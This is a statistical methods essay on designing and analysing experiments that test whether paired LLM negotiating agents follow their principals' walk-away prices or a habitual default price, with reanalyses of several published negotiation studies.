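The following design is for the sale of a used motorcycle and assumes that the no-limits control produced a default price of about $1,500. The seller's limit is $800, $1,200 or $1,600, and the buyer's is $1,400, $1,800 or $2,200. Each cell shows the Nash price first, then the price for a pair that keeps to $1,500 unless that price is outside a limit.

| Seller's limit | Buyer's limit $1,400 | Buyer's limit $1,800 | Buyer's limit $2,200 |
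|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | $1,100 or $1,400 | $1,300 or $1,500 | $1,500 or $1,500 |
| $1,200 | $1,300 or $1,400 | $1,500 or $1,500 | $1,700 or $1,500 |
| $1,600 | no acceptable price | $1,700 or $1,600 | $1,900 or $1,600 |

The grid is symmetrical about $1,500, so each cell either has a mirror image for the role comparison or is its own mirror image. The habitual pair would close all eight possible deals without violating a limit, so only its prices would reveal the habit.

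The two prompts, in outline, are:

| Part | Seller's agent | Buyer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Sell a used motorcycle for its owner. | Buy a used motorcycle for a client. |
| Private term | It is worth $c to the owner if it stays unsold. | It is worth $v to the client. |
| Aim | Get the owner the largest gain, p − c. No sale means no gain. | Get the client the largest gain, v − p. No purchase means no gain. |
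| Secrecy | Do not reveal the owner's figure. | Do not reveal the client's figure. |
| Procedure | Reason privately, then send a message and make, accept or reject an offer, or leave. There are ten rounds. | The same. |

In the no-limits control, each agent is told, in place of its private term, that its principal has named no figure and that it should not invent one. The seller's aim is then simply to get the highest price, and the buyer's to get the lowest. Every condition has 20 runs in which the seller opens and 20 in which the buyer opens, and half of each set uses a paraphrased prompt. To save runs, most of the controls use only the four cells that combine a seller's limit of $800 or $1,200 with a buyer's limit of $1,800 or $2,200. The habitual price is $1,500 in all four, while the Nash price ranges from $1,300 to $1,700.

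| Condition | Cells or versions | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid, same-model pair, limits private | 9 | 360 |
| No limits, motorcycle and invented good | 2 | 80 |
| Invented good, with limits | 4 | 160 |
| Motorcycle, all figures multiplied by 0.87 | 4 | 160 |
| Both limits known to both agents | 4 | 160 |
| Offers without messages | 4 | 160 |
| Second model with itself, and both mixed pairings | 12 | 480 |
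| Scripted buyer, and scripted seller | 8 | 320 |

That makes 1,880 negotiations, compared with 9,840 in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. The first two rows, with 440 runs, are enough to estimate both slopes and the default. Twenty runs per opener is a starting figure, because the number needed depends on how much prices vary within a cell. The no-limits runs come first. If they show a default of $1,900 instead of $1,500, all the limits in the grid should move up by $400.

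## Separating the principals' effect from the model's default in the data

If two agents agree on their habitual price unless a principal's limit rules it out, their prices will still rise and fall with the limits. A correlation between prices and limits therefore does not show that the agents bargained from those limits.

### A default price cut off at the limits

Call the default price d. The pair agrees on c if the seller's limit is above d, on v if the buyer's limit is below d, and on d otherwise. In each case, the price is the middle one of three figures:

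p = median(c, d, v).

The table compares this rule, for d = $1,450, with the midpoint price of the Nash solution and with a seller's agent that always gets $450 more than its limit.

| Seller's limit | Buyer's limit | Default of $1,450, cut off at the limits | Midpoint | Seller's limit plus $450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,900 | $1,450 | $1,450 | $1,450 |
| $1,400 | $1,900 | $1,450 | $1,650 | $1,850 |
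| $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,450 | $1,250 | $1,450 |
| $1,600 | $1,900 | $1,600 | $1,750 | $1,900 (the buyer's limit) |

When the seller's limit is $1,000 and the buyer's is $1,900, the default price, the midpoint and the fixed mark-up all give $1,450. Raising the seller's limit to $1,400 leaves the default price unchanged and raises the midpoint by $200. Raising it again to $1,600 pushes the default price up by $150, because the seller can't accept less, but raises the midpoint by only $100. The pair that ignores its principals then looks more responsive than the pair that splits the difference. Comparisons are therefore useful only when the default price lies inside the bargaining range both before and after the change. Even then, lowering only the buyer's limit from $1,900 to $1,500, with the seller's at $1,000, doesn't distinguish the default from the fixed mark-up, because both still give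 $1,450.

Cells where the default lies outside the range between the two limits can be misleading, as the grid that Deng and colleagues used shows. Its limits run from $1,000 to $1,900 in steps of $100, and the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's in 45 cells. If a pair followed the cut-off rule with d = $1,450 in all 45, its prices would have a correlation of 0.87 with the midpoints, and a regression would give a slope of 0.27 for each limit, about the same as for human subjects in the laboratory. In the 25 cells where the default lies inside the range, the slope would be zero. The midpoint rule gives a slope of 0.5 whether the tester uses all 45 cells or only those 25. A slope that drops sharply when the tester leaves out the other 20 cells is therefore a sign that the pair is following the model's default.

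A model's default price varies from run to run, so it should lie well inside the range between the two sides' limits. Suppose the default has a mean of $1,450 and a standard deviation of $100. A seller's limit of $1,400 would then raise any lower prices to $1,400, and the average to about $1,470. A limit of $1,250, two standard deviations below the mean, would raise the average by less than $1.

A price exactly on a limit is ambiguous too. In *LLM Rationalis?*, same-model pairs bargained over a house with a seller's limit of $225,000, a buyer's limit of $235,000 and an asking price of $240,000 that both agents could see. When the agents had no details of the house, two copies of GPT-4.1-mini settled at a median of $225,000 in all six versions of the scenario, whichever side had more leverage. The model could have a default price of $225,000 or lower, or the seller's agent could simply concede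 as far as its limit allows. When the agents had the details, two copies of GPT-4.1-nano settled at a median of $235,000 in five of the six versions. The seller's agent could have bargained well, or both agents could have aimed for the asking price and settled at the most the buyer could accept. Because the limits were the same in every version, the prices can't distinguish between these explanations.

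### Averaging the bias

Deng and colleagues summarise their prices with a normalised price bias, the seller's share of the surplus minus one half, which is positive when the price favours the seller. Over a symmetrical grid, the average bias is zero under both the midpoint rule and a default at the centre of the grid, so a zero average cannot distinguish the two.

Reflecting the limits about $1,450 turns the cell with limits of $1,000 and $1,500 into the cell with limits of $1,400 and $1,900. The habitual pair agrees on $1,450 in both cells, which is $200 (40 per cent of the surplus) above the midpoint in the first and the same amount below it in the second. The biases cancel in this way across the whole grid.

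Averaging the size of the bias without its sign avoids this problem. On Deng and colleagues' grid, that average is zero for the midpoint rule and 32 per cent for the cut-off default. They report about 8.7 per cent. Their formula keeps the sign, but they say prices are on average within 8.7 per cent of the midpoint, which suggests that they averaged sizes. If so, 8.7 per cent is much too small for a pair that kept returning to $1,450. If they kept the signs, the figure fits either rule with a slight advantage for the seller. Their map of average prices by cell is better evidence than this one number.

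The grocery sales that Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran have the same weakness, but their design would suit a test of slopes well because neither limit ever rules out a price in the middle of an item's price band. If a pair habitually settled there, a regression of price on the two limits would give slopes of zero without leaving out any trials.

### The regression

A regression combines all the suitable cells:

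p = α + β_v·v + β_c·c + γ·r + error.

Here r is a reference price that both agents can see. The coefficients β_v, β_c and γ are how much the price changes when the buyer's limit, the seller's limit and the reference price, respectively, rise by a dollar. The constant α is the part of the price that depends on none of these, so a remembered market price would appear there. The error is the remaining variation in price, including differences between runs with identical prompts.

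| How the pair sets its price | α | β_v | β_c | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the limits | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sealed offers, with r as the middle of the expected range | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Remembered price of $1,450 | $1,450 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Visible reference price | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Seller's limit plus $450 | $450 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Buyer's limit minus $450 | −$450 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

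A percentage mark-up gives a slope above one. If the seller's agent always gets 25 per cent more than its principal's limit, β_c is 1.25.

The estimates may fall between two rows. If α is zero and β_v, β_c and γ are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the price is a weighted average of the midpoint between the limits (40 per cent) and the reference price (60 per cent). With limits of $1,000 and $2,000 and a list price of $1,800, the pair would agree on $1,680. Here the three slopes add up to one, and doubling every figure in the prompts doubles the price. If the slopes add up to less than one and α is positive, a fixed figure from outside the prompts is probably influencing the price.

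The regression can't separate γ from α if r is the same in every run, so the tester needs at least two reference prices for each pair of limits. Oh and colleagues varied only the seller's first asking price in their camera sales, so their data give an estimate of γ but not of β_v or β_c. The data also don't isolate same-model pairs.

Opening offers don't belong in this regression. Suppose a seller's agent always opens about $800 above its limit and the final price follows the opening offer. The limit then determines the price through the opening offer. If the tester adds the opening offer to the regression, β_c falls towards zero and the limit appears not to matter. An instruction to open high, like the one that some GPT-4o sellers received in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, can have its own term because the tester chooses who gets it.

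In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, and two parts of the owners' instructions varied together. Items sold for roughly $6 more if their owners had asked for aggressive bargaining, but these owners had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic accounted for asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant.

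### Failed deals and limit violations

Only completed deals have a price, and this alone can create a slope. Suppose a pair's habitual price again varies around $1,450 with a standard deviation of $100, but the seller's agent now ends talks whenever that price is below its limit.

| Seller's limit | Share of negotiations that close | Average price of completed deals |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | almost 100% | $1,450 |
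| $1,400 | 69% | $1,501 |
| $1,500 | 31% | $1,564 |

The limit never makes the seller's agent ask for more. The average rises only because the low prices disappear from the data. Completed deals will instead understate the response if the agents that respond most strongly to a high limit are also the ones that hold out until the talks fail.

If deal rates differ greatly between two cells, their prices may not be comparable. If the rates differ only slightly, the tester can calculate how much the difference could distort the price comparison. Suppose 95 per cent of negotiations end in a deal when the seller's limit is lower and 85 per cent when it is higher. The tester removes the most expensive tenth of the lower-limit deals and compares the two cells' average prices, then restores those deals, removes the cheapest tenth and compares again. As long as raising the seller's limit never causes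 a deal, the true effect on prices, among negotiations that would end in a deal at either limit, lies between the two results.

Deal rates also need a separate analysis that includes every run. Anthropic did this when it compared two of its models, Claude Opus 4.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In the two runs of the market that mixed the models, an item was 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell if Opus was selling it, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The price analysis used the 782 completed deals from all four runs, two of which had only Opus agents. Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Anthropic warns that completed deals were not a random selection, so these figures may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

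Prices alone can exaggerate what a principal gains. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by having it bargain against itself for profit. In one version of the training and one information condition, the price in completed deals rose by 0.21 of the surplus in the seller's favour. The seller's average gain across all trials rose by only 0.15 because the trained pair closed fewer deals. The buyer's average gain fell by 0.22. Bergemann and colleagues found a similar trade-off between surplus share and deal rate when they trained Qwen3 models to bargain with a fixed model from another company. Imitating good negotiations roughly doubled the trained agent's share of the surplus but lowered its deal rate. Further training by trial and error raised the deal rate but reduced the agent's share somewhat.

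Deals that violate a principal's limit should stay in the price regression. If the seller's limit is $1,400 and the pair agrees on $1,350, that price is still evidence of how the pair sets prices. Removing such deals would cut off the low prices and create the same false slope as before. They can reasonably be left out of an analysis of surplus shares, because a share has no clear meaning when one side loses money. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* ran 2,160 same-model negotiations but analysed shares in only 1,998, leaving out 24 that ended without agreement and 138 in which one side accepted a loss. This exclusion affects some models much more than others. GPT-4o-mini accepted loss-making contracts 36.2 per cent of the time and the three flagship models never did, so the remaining data leave out GPT-4o-mini's worst results.

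The violation rate should cover every run, including cells where no price suits both principals. In those cells of Deng and colleagues' grid, about 5 per cent of negotiations still ended in a deal. The flagship models in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* had no loss-making contracts in 720 same-model negotiations, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 per cent.

### Dividing up the variation

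The variation in prices can be divided into the parts due to the principals' terms, the item and random sampling of the model's words. In the four central cells of the design for the motorcycle, the seller's limit is $800 or $1,200 and the buyer's is $1,800 or $2,200. If a pair's average price in each cell is the midpoint between the limits, the averages are $1,300, $1,500, $1,500 and $1,700, which have a variance of 20,000. If prices within each cell have a standard deviation of $100, sampling adds a variance of 10,000. The terms then account for two thirds of the total variance, whereas they would account for none of it if the pair had a fixed default.

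This fraction depends on the test's design as well as on the agents. If the tester had set each side's two limits $200 apart instead of $400, the terms would account for a variance of only 5,000 in the same responsive pair's deals, or one third of the total, but the slopes would still be 0.5. Slopes are therefore better for comparing studies, and the variance split is more useful for describing how predictable deals are in one setting.

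In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the four factors analysed together explain 15.4 per cent of the variance in the buyer's surplus share. Patience, which the prompts announced to both agents, accounts for 13.8 percentage points, the model's tier for 1.3, the buyer's private type for 0.3 and the choice of who opens for almost nothing. These figures average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. The paper's headline figure of 90 per cent for patience is a share of the explained variance, not of the total.

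The remaining 85 per cent is not all random, because it includes differences between companies' models. The analysis has a factor for a model's tier but none for the company that made it, and the buyer's average share was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's. It's therefore better to split the variance separately for each model. The agents may have responded to the buyer's type even though the figure for it is small, because the buyer's share stays about the same for both types if the payment follows the type closely. Prices or payments would show such a response.

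With several items, most of the variation in price comes from differences between the items, because a motorcycle costs more than a bag of rice however the price is set. Anthropic's analysis of prices removed these differences by giving each item its own constant α. However, each seller's minimum price for an item was the same in all four runs, so the constant also absorbed the effect of that minimum. The data can show whether Opus sold an item for more than Haiku did, but not how much the price would have changed if the seller's minimum had been different.

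Outcomes can also vary with who writes the instructions. According to *Agentic Interactions*, principals' gender and personality had substantial explanatory power for their agents' outcomes, even though the agents had no access to this information. If several people write the prompts, the tester needs several runs per writer to separate the writer's effect from random sampling.

### Clustering by item

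Eighty negotiations over ten items give less information than eighty over eighty items. If the model misjudges the price of rice, every negotiation over rice shares the error. Statisticians call the negotiations over one item a cluster. For an average price, the usual correction divides the number of negotiations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of negotiations per item and ρ is the correlation between two negotiations over the same item. Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran eight negotiations for each of ten groceries in each information condition. If ρ were 0.1, the divisor would be 1.7, and their 80 negotiations would give about as much information as 47 independent ones.

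Estimating the slopes with a separate constant for each item removes differences in price level, but prices may still follow the limits more closely for some items than for others. Standard errors clustered by item allow for this (Anthropic clustered its errors by seller), but they are unreliable when there are only a few clusters. With ten items, a simpler method is to estimate β_c and β_v for each item and treat the ten estimates of each slope as ten observations. An experiment with only one item, such as a motorcycle, can measure precisely how a pair bargains over that item, but it can't show whether the result holds for others.

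### How many negotiations are enough

To compare the average price in two cells, the number of completed deals needed in each is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)² = 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of prices within a cell and Δ is the shift that the tester wants to detect. The figure 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level, which means a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the true averages are equal. The figure 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80 per cent, the chance of detecting a shift that really is as large as Δ.

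With a standard deviation of $100, detecting a $50 shift takes about 63 completed deals per cell, and detecting a $100 shift takes about 16. Failed negotiations don't count, so if only 80 per cent of runs end in a deal, getting 63 deals takes about 79 runs.

A standard deviation of $100 is plausible but slightly optimistic. In *LLM Rationalis?*, the middle half of prices from same-model pairs covered a band about $1,400 to $2,000 wide, depending on the model, in a bargaining range of $10,000. If prices are roughly normally distributed, this implies a standard deviation of 10 to 15 per cent of the range, or $100 to $150 for limits $1,000 apart. At $150, the number of deals needed rises from 63 to about 140. A pilot of 20 or 30 runs in one cell will give a better estimate for the model being tested.

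Making larger changes to the limits is the most efficient way to gain precision. Under the midpoint rule, raising the seller's limit by $100 moves the price by $50, so the tester needs 63 deals per cell. Raising it by $400 moves the price by $200, so four deals per cell would be enough in principle. The default has to stay inside the range, which restricts the size of the change.

Combining cells also makes the estimates more precise. With a standard deviation of $100, the ten runs in each of Deng and colleagues' cells are enough to reliably detect only shifts of about $125 or more between two cells. But the 25 cells where a default of $1,450 lies inside the range contain 250 runs, enough to estimate each slope to within about 0.09 if nearly all of them end in a deal. Although the motorcycle design has only 160 runs in its four central cells, its limits are further apart, so it would estimate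 each slope to within about 0.08.

### Responsive, anchored or undetermined

The final step is to turn the estimates into a verdict, separately for each limit. The tester uses only cells in which the default, measured in the control without limits, lies at least two standard deviations inside both limits. The verdict depends on the 95 per cent confidence interval for the slope:

- **responsive** if the whole interval is above 0.15
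- **anchored** if the whole interval is below 0.15
- **undetermined** if the interval includes 0.15, or if the deal rates differ so much that failed deals could change the answer.

The threshold of 0.15 is a judgement. It is well below the slope of one third for sealed offers with hidden limits and somewhat below the 0.25 of human subjects. In the motorcycle design, an estimate of 0.33 would have an interval from 0.25 to 0.41 and count as responsive. An estimate of zero would have an interval from −0.08 to 0.08 and count as anchored. An estimate of 0.20 would be undetermined and require more runs. A non-significant slope is not enough to call a pair anchored, since a small experiment will often miss a real response.

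The pair gets a label only if both limits get the same one. If the seller's agent always gets $450 above its limit, the price responds to the seller's limit but not to the buyer's, and the tester should report that instead of a single label. When a pair is anchored, γ and the control without limits help show whether the anchor is a visible price or a remembered one. The tester should also report the violation rate next to the label, because a pair can respond to both limits and still occasionally break one.

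This rule applies to limits that are values or costs. If the seller's limit is a dealer's offer, a slope of zero may be correct.

By this standard, the result from the GPT-4.1-mini pair that kept settling at $225,000 is undetermined, and repeating the negotiation with the same limits wouldn't change that. A useful next test would be to lower the seller's limit to $215,000. If the price stayed at $225,000, the pair would probably be defaulting to that figure. If it fell to $215,000, the seller's agent might be giving away the whole surplus, or the default might be lower still, and the tester would have to lower the limit again to find out.

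## Whether prices follow walk-away prices

Three groups of researchers varied the price limits across hundreds or thousands of negotiations, and each included some same-model pairs. Deng and colleagues at Google varied both sides' limits independently. A 2025 study of consumer purchases varied only the buyer's. Bergemann and colleagues' tournament varied both, but drew both from the item's market price.

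### A hundred combinations of limits

The Google experiment is the oldest of the three and has the cleanest design. Deng and colleagues presented it in 2024 at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, as a proof of concept and not an evaluation of any model. Two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargained ten times at each of the grid's 100 combinations of hidden limits, which ranged from $1,000 to $1,900 on each side. Both agents had instructions to be patient. They couldn't chat, because every message had to be an offer, a counteroffer, an acceptance, a rejection or an end to the conversation.

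The deal rate of 91.8 per cent was fairly even across the 45 combinations in which the buyer's limit was above the seller's, with at least 70 per cent in every combination and 90 or 100 per cent in most. In the 45 combinations where no price suited both sides, about 5 per cent of negotiations ended in a deal, and the rate was highest where the two limits were close. In the worst case, with a seller's limit of $1,900 and a buyer's limit of $1,800, four of the ten runs ended in a sale. In a printed example of such an error, a buyer's agent with a limit of $1,100 accepted $1,200 because it was "close to my maximum acceptable price".

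So the agents nearly always recognised whether a sale was possible, though a pair with a habitual price could have done the same. The high deal rates are more useful for checking the prices, because failed negotiations were too rare to create much of a false slope.

Some of the sales that failed also had more than a little to gain. The pair realised 92.7 per cent of the possible gains, hardly more than the share of deals it closed. In the sealed-offer equilibrium, where only sales with little to gain fail, traders realise 84 per cent of the possible gains by closing 56 per cent of the deals.

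### What the 8.7 per cent means

How much the average deviation of 8.7 per cent proves depends on whether Deng and colleagues kept the signs when they averaged.

If the 8.7 per cent is an average of sizes, and each price was a weighted average of the midpoint and a default of $1,450, then the default's weight on this grid would be at most about 11 per cent. Each slope would then be at least 0.45, which would be strong evidence that prices followed both limits.

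If the figure is an average of signed deviations, it is much weaker evidence. A pair that agreed on $1,500 whenever the limits allowed it would have an average deviation of about +7 per cent, because $1,500 is slightly above the centre of the grid. Such a habit is plausible, since $1,500 was the seller's usual second ask in the printed dialogues.

The paper's wording suggests that the average is taken over absolute values, but a later experiment in the paper suggests that positive and negative values can cancel out. That experiment reports an average of "about 0" for a curve that oscillates around zero, which could not happen if the average ignored signs.

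In nine of the 45 cells, the limits are only $100 apart. The three printed deals at limits of $1,000 and $1,100 were at $1,000, $1,100 and $1,200, the last of which exceeded the buyer's limit. Each price was therefore at least half the surplus away from the midpoint. If that was typical, these nine cells would raise the average distance from the midpoint to at least 10 per cent of the surplus, unless the deals were averaged within each cell first. The seller's agent therefore probably got about 58.7 per cent of the surplus on average. That result is consistent with either a price that follows both limits or a habit of agreeing on about $1,500.

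The map of average prices is better evidence. With a default of $1,500, 29 of the 45 cells would have exactly that price, forming a large flat block. Under the midpoint rule, prices in the same cells would range from $1,250 to $1,700. Deng and colleagues describe a smooth transition from the corner where both limits are low to the corner where both are high. That description is consistent with a steadily rising midpoint, but would be hard to apply to a map with such a large flat block.

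Some of the transition would appear under any pricing rule, though. Along the edge of the map where the limits are $100 apart, the price has to rise from about $1,050 to about $1,850 because no other price is acceptable to both sides. Judging from the map, prices probably respond to both limits beyond this forced rise, but the paper reports no slope for either.

### The buyer's limit with both limits known

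A second experiment in the same paper gives a slope for one side. Deng and colleagues told both agents both limits, kept the seller's at $1,000 and raised the buyer's from $1,000 to $2,900. (Their introduction says that they varied the seller's limit, but their description of the experiment and their graph have the buyer's.)

Once the buyer's limit reached $2,000, the seller's share of the surplus settled at about 63%. Because the seller's limit was fixed, each extra dollar in the buyer's limit then raised the price by about 63 cents. The price would be about $1,630 at a buyer's limit of $2,000 and about $2,200 at $2,900.

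Neither a habitual price nor a fixed mark-up fits this result. If the pair had kept agreeing on $1,500, the seller's share would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.26 over that range. If they had kept agreeing on $630 above the seller's limit, the share would have fallen from 0.63 to 0.33.

However, the wording of the prompts may have contributed to this. A sentence in them described the other side's limit as, in a sense, the agent's own target price, which pushes the seller's agent to ask for more when the buyer's limit goes up. That sentence can't be the whole explanation, because the share was also steady, at about 0.78, in a version for agents in a hurry, whose prompts didn't include it.

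If the seller's share had stayed at 0.63 at other seller limits, the slope of the price in the seller's limit would be 0.37. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment never varied the seller's limit. Both agents could also see both limits, which they can't in most real negotiations.

### Bigger budgets, smaller discounts

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba on 50 real products, including cars, electronics and homes. Every model bought from every model, including itself, which made 81 pairings, nine of them between copies of the same model. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated for each product. Each pairing bargained over each product five times, once for each of five buyer budgets.

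Only the buyer's limit varied. Each product had a single wholesale cost, so the experiment can't show how prices respond to the seller's limit.

The discount from the retail price shrank as the budget rose, and the largest and smallest average discounts differed by nearly nine percentage points. Buyers' agents with large budgets tended to accept the first price within budget, although their instructions were to get the lowest price possible. Zhu and colleagues call this early settlement.

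Whether this is a fault depends on what the budget means. If it is what the product is worth to the buyer, a higher budget means a higher walk-away price, and bargaining would normally lead to a higher price. Zhu and colleagues instead use it to mean a spending cap, such as an account balance. A buyer with an extra $5,000 in the bank doesn't value a car any more than before, and would want the agent to bargain just as hard.

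The Toyota Camry in their data, for example, has a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale cost of $21,596. The table gives the discount that the Nash formula predicts on each reading. The last column assumes that the car is worth $28,000 to the buyer, so without a cap the two sides would agree on $24,798.

| Budget level | Amount | Discount if the budget is the buyer's value | Discount if the budget is only a cap |
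|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 × wholesale | $17,277 | no acceptable price | no acceptable price |
| Wholesale | $21,596 | 20% | 20% |
| Halfway to retail | $24,296 | 15% | 10% |
| Retail | $26,995 | 10% | 8% |
| 1.2 × retail | $32,394 | 0% | 8% |

Discounts shrink in both columns, so a downward trend across all five budgets doesn't show which reading is right. In earlier examples, the cut-off rule marked a pair that ignored its principals, but it is the right behaviour for an agent whose budget is only a spending cap. Comparing the two highest budgets can separate the readings, because neither prevents a purchase at or below the retail price. An agent that treats its budget as a cap should get the same discount with both. If the discount is smaller with the higher budget, the agent is treating the buyer's money as willingness to pay. The nine-point gap covers all five budgets, so it doesn't show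 whether the discount changes between the top two.

At the top budget, some buyers' agents paid more than the retail price, which is a fault on either reading if the product is on sale elsewhere at that price. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and the two Qwen2.5 models all did this to some degree, while the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, the seller's agent often asked for the budget early, the buyer's agent revealed it, and the seller's agent then raised its price towards that figure.

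Zhu and colleagues say they told buyers' agents not to reveal the budget unless necessary. The shortened prompt in the body of the paper contains this rule, but the longer one in the appendix doesn't. If the agents received the longer prompt, they weren't breaking an explicit rule when they named their budgets. In either case, the price rose because the seller's agent learned the budget, and hiding it more carefully might prevent much of the increase.

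### Which prices the discount covers

The average discounts may also include failed talks. Zhu and colleagues calculate the discount from the last price proposed, which exists even when no deal is reached, and their discount formula isn't explicitly restricted to successful sales, as their profit formula is.

The gap is small enough to suggest that the low-budget average may include failed talks. At the lowest budget, any purchase within the budget is at least 20 per cent below retail, even for a product with no retail margin, and at least 36 per cent below on the Camry. The average discount on such purchases would probably exceed the top-budget average by much more than nine points. Either many of the low-budget deals exceeded the buyer's limit, or the average includes the seller's last ask in failed talks.

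If the trend covers only completed deals, a low budget forces a large discount, however the agents bargain. If it also covers failed talks, nothing forces the seller's last ask down, so a lower ask would suggest that buyers' agents with small budgets pressed harder or that sellers' agents gave way to them.

### What the budgets show about same-model pairs

The comparison of budgets averages over all the models, and eight in nine pairings were between different models. The clearest figure for a same-model pair is from DeepSeek-R1, two copies of which agreed on an average discount of 6.1 per cent in the 39 sales that all seven pairings compared had completed. The discount was 3 to 5 per cent when R1 sold to three weaker models and 11 to 17 per cent when it bought from them. These figures don't show how a same-model pair's prices change with the buyer's budget.

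The average over all pairings is a poor guide to same-model pairs because the seller's model mattered far more than the buyer's. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. The overall effect of budgets therefore depends on which seller models were included, and a particular model paired with itself could respond to budgets much more or much less than the average.

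Models also differed widely in how often they broke their limits. GPT-4o-mini overspent its budget in 0.36 per cent of negotiations and Qwen2.5-7B in 11.76 per cent. Sales below wholesale ranged from 0.31 per cent for o4-mini to 7.91 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Buyers' agents overspent only when the budget was below the retail price, where an agent may have to turn down a deal to stay within its limit. Each model's rates are averages over all of its opponents.

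### Surplus shares in the tournament

Bergemann and colleagues tested five models in all 25 combinations of buyer and seller, using the same 600 listings for each combination. Of the 15,000 negotiations, 3,000 were between two copies of one model. In 2,000 of those 3,000, the buyer's limit was at least as high as the seller's.

They sorted the sales into five tiers by the buyer's limit and compared the surplus shares. A steady share across tiers is evidence that prices scale with value. Suppose one pair trades headphones, with a seller's limit of $20 and a buyer's limit of $40, and a car, with limits of $2,000 and $4,000. If the pair splits the surplus evenly, the prices are $30 and $3,000. If it always adds $10 to the seller's limit, the headphones still sell for $30, but the car sells for $2,010 and the seller gets only 0.5% of the surplus. Adding a fixed dollar amount like this would make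 the shares vary widely between tiers.

The published summary averages each model's results over all five opponents. In these averages, o3's share as a buyer varied by 6.1 percentage points across tiers and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 6.0, while GPT-4.1's varied by 12.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 12.8. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that strong negotiators adjust their offers to the item's value better than weaker ones do.

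The appendix also breaks down the buyer's share of the surplus by opponent. The table shows this share, in per cent, when both agents ran on the same model, and the share of possible deals that the pair closed.

| Model on both sides | Lowest tier | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest tier | All tiers | Deals closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 26.8 | 37.1 | 35.0 | 34.5 | 28.0 | 32.3 | 99.3 |
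| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.4 | 38.1 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 31.6 | 36.6 | 96.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1 | 38.3 | 42.2 | 39.8 | 42.2 | 38.9 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.6 | 47.5 | 49.1 | 47.5 | 54.9 | 48.5 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.1 | 26.3 | 35.8 | 28.4 | 30.3 | 29.8 | 89.0 |

The contrast between strong and weak models disappears when each model bargains with a copy of itself. The gap between a pair's highest and lowest tiers is about 10 to 12 points for every model, and it is smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest buyer in the tournament. Flash's uneven results came from matches against other models, especially when it bought from DeepSeek-V3 and its share rose from 19.0 per cent in the lowest tier to 48.8 per cent in the highest.

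Much of the remaining variation could be chance, because each tier contains only about 80 sales per pair. If the buyer's share has a standard deviation of 25 points across sales, the highest and lowest of five tier averages would typically differ by six or seven points even if the true averages were identical. Prices therefore scaled roughly with value in all five same-model pairs.

The seller's agent did better in all of these pairs, though only slightly with DeepSeek-V3. The seller always posted the first price, so the advantage may come from being the seller or from going first.

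### Value or market price

Prices can scale with value without following the limits. The agents could look up the price history from which the limits came, so a pair could ignore its limits and agree on some fraction of the market price.

One of the listings, a Dyson hair dryer, had sold for between $365.49 and $429.99. Under the tournament's rules, the seller's limit for it could be from about $219 to $329, and the buyer's from about $146 to $436. The seller's limit is always below the historical low. By a simple calculation, the buyer's limit is also below it in about 56 per cent of the cases where a sale of the hair dryer is possible. For the Craigslist listings, which make up most of the catalogue and have a high price twice the low, the figure is about 19 per cent.

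An agent pair that insisted on a market price would therefore miss many sales or break the buyer's limit. The same-model pairs closed 89 to 99 per cent of the possible sales, and each model violated its own limit in under 1 per cent of these across all its matches. The pairs must therefore at least have lowered their prices when the buyer's limit required it. A pair that used a default price and departed from it only when a limit required would do the same.

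The tiers give weak evidence that three of the five pairs did more than apply a market price. A buyer can be in the top tier because the item is expensive or because the random draw set the limit high relative to the item's price. If a pair priced by the market alone, buyers whose limits were high relative to the item's price would keep more of the surplus, so the buyer's share should rise from the lowest tier to the highest. It rose by 10 points for GPT-4.1 and 11 for DeepSeek-V3, but by only one or two points for the other three pairs. The evidence is weak because item prices differ so much that the expected rise may be small anyway.

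There is less evidence on the seller's limit. This limit is always at least 10 per cent below the historical low, so a habitual price near the market never conflicts with it. Bergemann and colleagues report the seller's share by tiers of the seller's limit, but only as an average over all opponents. Across those tiers, o3's share stayed between 75 and 79 per cent, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 55 to 45 per cent.

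One could estimate the actual slopes from the tournament's records. Dividing the price and both limits by the item's historical low would remove the differences between cheap and expensive items, and a regression on the two rescaled limits would then show how much each one moved the price. The estimate would be more precise for the buyer, because in the Craigslist listings the buyer's limit ranges from 40 to 210 per cent of the historical low, while the seller's ranges only from 60 to 90. If prices scatter by about 17 per cent of the historical low, the 380 or so completed sales of one same-model pair would fix the seller's slope only to within about 0.2, which is enough to distinguish 0.5 from zero but not from one third.

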